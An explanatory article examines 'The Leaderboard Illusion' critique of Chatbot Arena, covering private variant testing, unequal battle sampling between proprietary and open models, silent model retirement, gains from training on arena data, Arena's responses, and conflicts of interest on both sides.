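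Luck is easier to remove than unequal testing, because it affects only the votes that the developer used to choose the variant. Discarding those votes and scoring the chosen variant on new ones would remove the bias from luck. Arena planned a weaker rule, under which it would mark a score as "provisional" until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

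Collecting more votes removes only part of the luck if the arena pools them with the old ones. With 2,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 16 points too high. Another 2,000 votes would halve the error, leaving the score about eight points too high when the "provisional" mark came off. The best of ten identical variants would start 12 points too high and never be marked provisional.

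### Who received the battles?

Singh and colleagues estimated each group's share of the arena's data from the number of battles its models had fought. The last column divides each share by the number of models:

| Group | Models | Share of the data | Average share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| "Fully open-source" | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

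The paper puts a model in the last group if it has a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, even if the developer has not published the training data. Both open groups therefore count as open in a comparison with proprietary models. Together they have 38.6% of the data and about half the models, so the average proprietary model received about 1.7 times as much data as the average open one.

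Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models, because it left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Its own figure was 40.9%. The revised paper reports both open groups, and their total is within about two points of Arena's. Google alone had 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, so these two companies together had slightly more than all the open models. (Google's share includes its open Gemma models.)

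Cohere's web page about the study attributes 62.8% of the data to "proprietary model providers". In the paper, this is the combined share of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, but Meta's models were open-weight.

#### How often each model appeared

Arena chooses which models visitors see, and says it shows the best ones more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. New models also appear more often. In 2025 the best models were mostly proprietary, so showing the best models more often gave proprietary developers more battles, even though the rule did not depend on licence.

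Singh and colleagues emphasise the highest daily rate at which any one of a company's models appeared in battles. One OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in 34% of the battles sampled on a single day, while the highest rate for a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, was 3.4%. The OpenAI model was GPT-4.5, which reached its peak the day after the date in its name.

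Some open-weight models also appeared often on certain days. On 20 January, DeepSeek V3 and Microsoft's Phi-4 were each in about 13% of the sampled battles, while Claude 3 Opus, an older proprietary model, never exceeded 1.7%. Age and rank therefore explain much of the difference. The peaks also come from samples of only 100 to 204 battles a day, and a company with more models has more chances of an unusually high day, which is the best-of-N effect again. However, chance alone can't produce a gap as large as 34% to 3%.

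Fewer battles make a model's score less precise but don't lower it on average. An open-weight developer mainly loses information. A company that serves its own model to the arena receives every prompt that visitors send to the model. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have only public data or can ask the arena for 20% of the model's conversations.

#### Which models the arena retired

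The arena officially listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025. They called these models "silently deprecated" and reported that 64% of them were open.

These numbers don't quite fit together. The paper's percentages for each group work out only if the 205 include about 38 models that the arena had retired officially. That leaves about 167 retired without notice, of which 107, or 64%, were open. The arena had still retired far more models than it had announced, but fewer without notice than the paper's headline figure.

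Counting both kinds of retirement, the arena had stopped showing about 89% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones. About 14 open models and 24 proprietary ones were still in regular use. The official rule, which was hard to check, allowed the arena to retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three developers offered something better at the same price or less.

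Visitors' prompts change after a model retires, so retiring more open models makes open models' scores less reliable as a group, but not necessarily lower.

### Does arena data help a developer win?

To estimate how much training on arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model three times with the same amount of training, changing only the proportion of examples from arena battles. The other examples came from Cohere's mixture of instructions, maths, code and multilingual tasks. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

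| Share of training examples from the arena | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. The rise equals about 204 points on the arena's scale, and three-quarters of it came from the first 30% of arena data. MMLU scores fell slightly, so the training did not improve general knowledge.

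Arena replied that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge instead of human votes, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in the arena itself. The gain may well be a different size in the arena, but Arena-Hard's prompts come from arena visitors, so it would be surprising if there were no gain at all.

The experiment also had no comparison group trained on ordinary chat from another source, so we can't tell how much a developer gains from arena data in particular. Some of the improvement may have come from training on more everyday conversation of any kind, or from a style that GPT-4o rates highly.

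Arena users repeat some prompts, so a developer with last month's prompts knows a small part of next month's exactly and has a good idea of the rest. In 197,217 single-turn conversations with Cohere's models, removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by about 20%. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Some of these are probably well-known puzzles, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry".

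The arena has published some of its conversations, so open developers have some access to its data. One public set has 106,000 battles from June to August 2024. But a company that serves its own model gets prompts as visitors write them, while other developers have to wait for a release.

### What the arena agreed to change

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's reply accepted some of them in part:

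| Recommendation | Arena's response in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Continue to publish results only for publicly available models |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, but a temporary "provisional" mark if a developer tests more than ten in parallel |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Explain more clearly how it retires models |
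| Choose pairs of models to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Continue to show the best models more often |
| List every retired model | Mark retired models explicitly |

The first recommendation would end selective publication, but it would also make companies reveal the scores of unreleased products, and some would probably stop testing. Scoring released models only on fresh votes would remove the benefit of a lucky test score without forcing that disclosure, though developers who test more variants would keep their real advantage. Equal retirement would keep more open models in the arena, but if the best models are mostly proprietary, it would also retire some that are stronger than the open models that stay.

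Singh, Nan and colleagues revised some details of *The Leaderboard Illusion* but kept their main conclusions. The revised paper adds the confidence intervals and an appendix that calculates the gain separately for identical and different variants. The paper's NeurIPS 2025 abstract now attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" instead of naming Meta. In their slides for the conference, they repeated that private testing inflates scores, that proprietary developers receive 61.4% of the data and that access to this data encourages training for the arena.

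The researchers had an interest in the outcome too. Eight of the 13 worked for Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere competes with the companies the paper criticises. One of the eight, Sara Hooker, was Cohere's vice-president of research when she told BetaKit that the arena showed "a clear pattern of unreliability in rankings". Another of the 13 works at the Allen Institute, the paper's example of a laboratory whose models rarely appear. The paper discloses that Cohere had entered models, and says the study began after the company noticed one of them was getting few battles.

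These ties are a good reason to check the paper's interpretations, especially its simulations. They matter less for the battle counts, because those come largely from data the arena published, and Arena's figure for the open models' share is nearly the same as the paper's.

### Who pays for the arena?

The company that runs the arena has a conflict of interest because it sells evaluations to AI laboratories, and some of these customers may be companies whose models it ranks. Its business also depends on leading developers continuing to enter their models.

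Blind voting limits the influence a customer could buy, because visitors don't know whose answers they are judging. But the company still decides how often a model appears, how many variants a developer may test and when to retire a model, and blind voting doesn't protect these decisions from a customer's influence. Singh and colleagues criticised these decisions in 2025. None of the evidence in that dispute concerned payments, so it doesn't show whether paying customers get better treatment.

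People can also manipulate the votes. The arena's defences against this include bot detection and limits on voting. Singh and colleagues did not study this kind of manipulation.

One proposal is for the arena to regularly publish, for example every quarter, a list of every model it has tested or retired and how often each one faced each opponent, so that the company's decisions are easier to check. If outsiders also had a list of paying customers, they could check whether customers' models appear more often or stay longer than others of the same age and rank.
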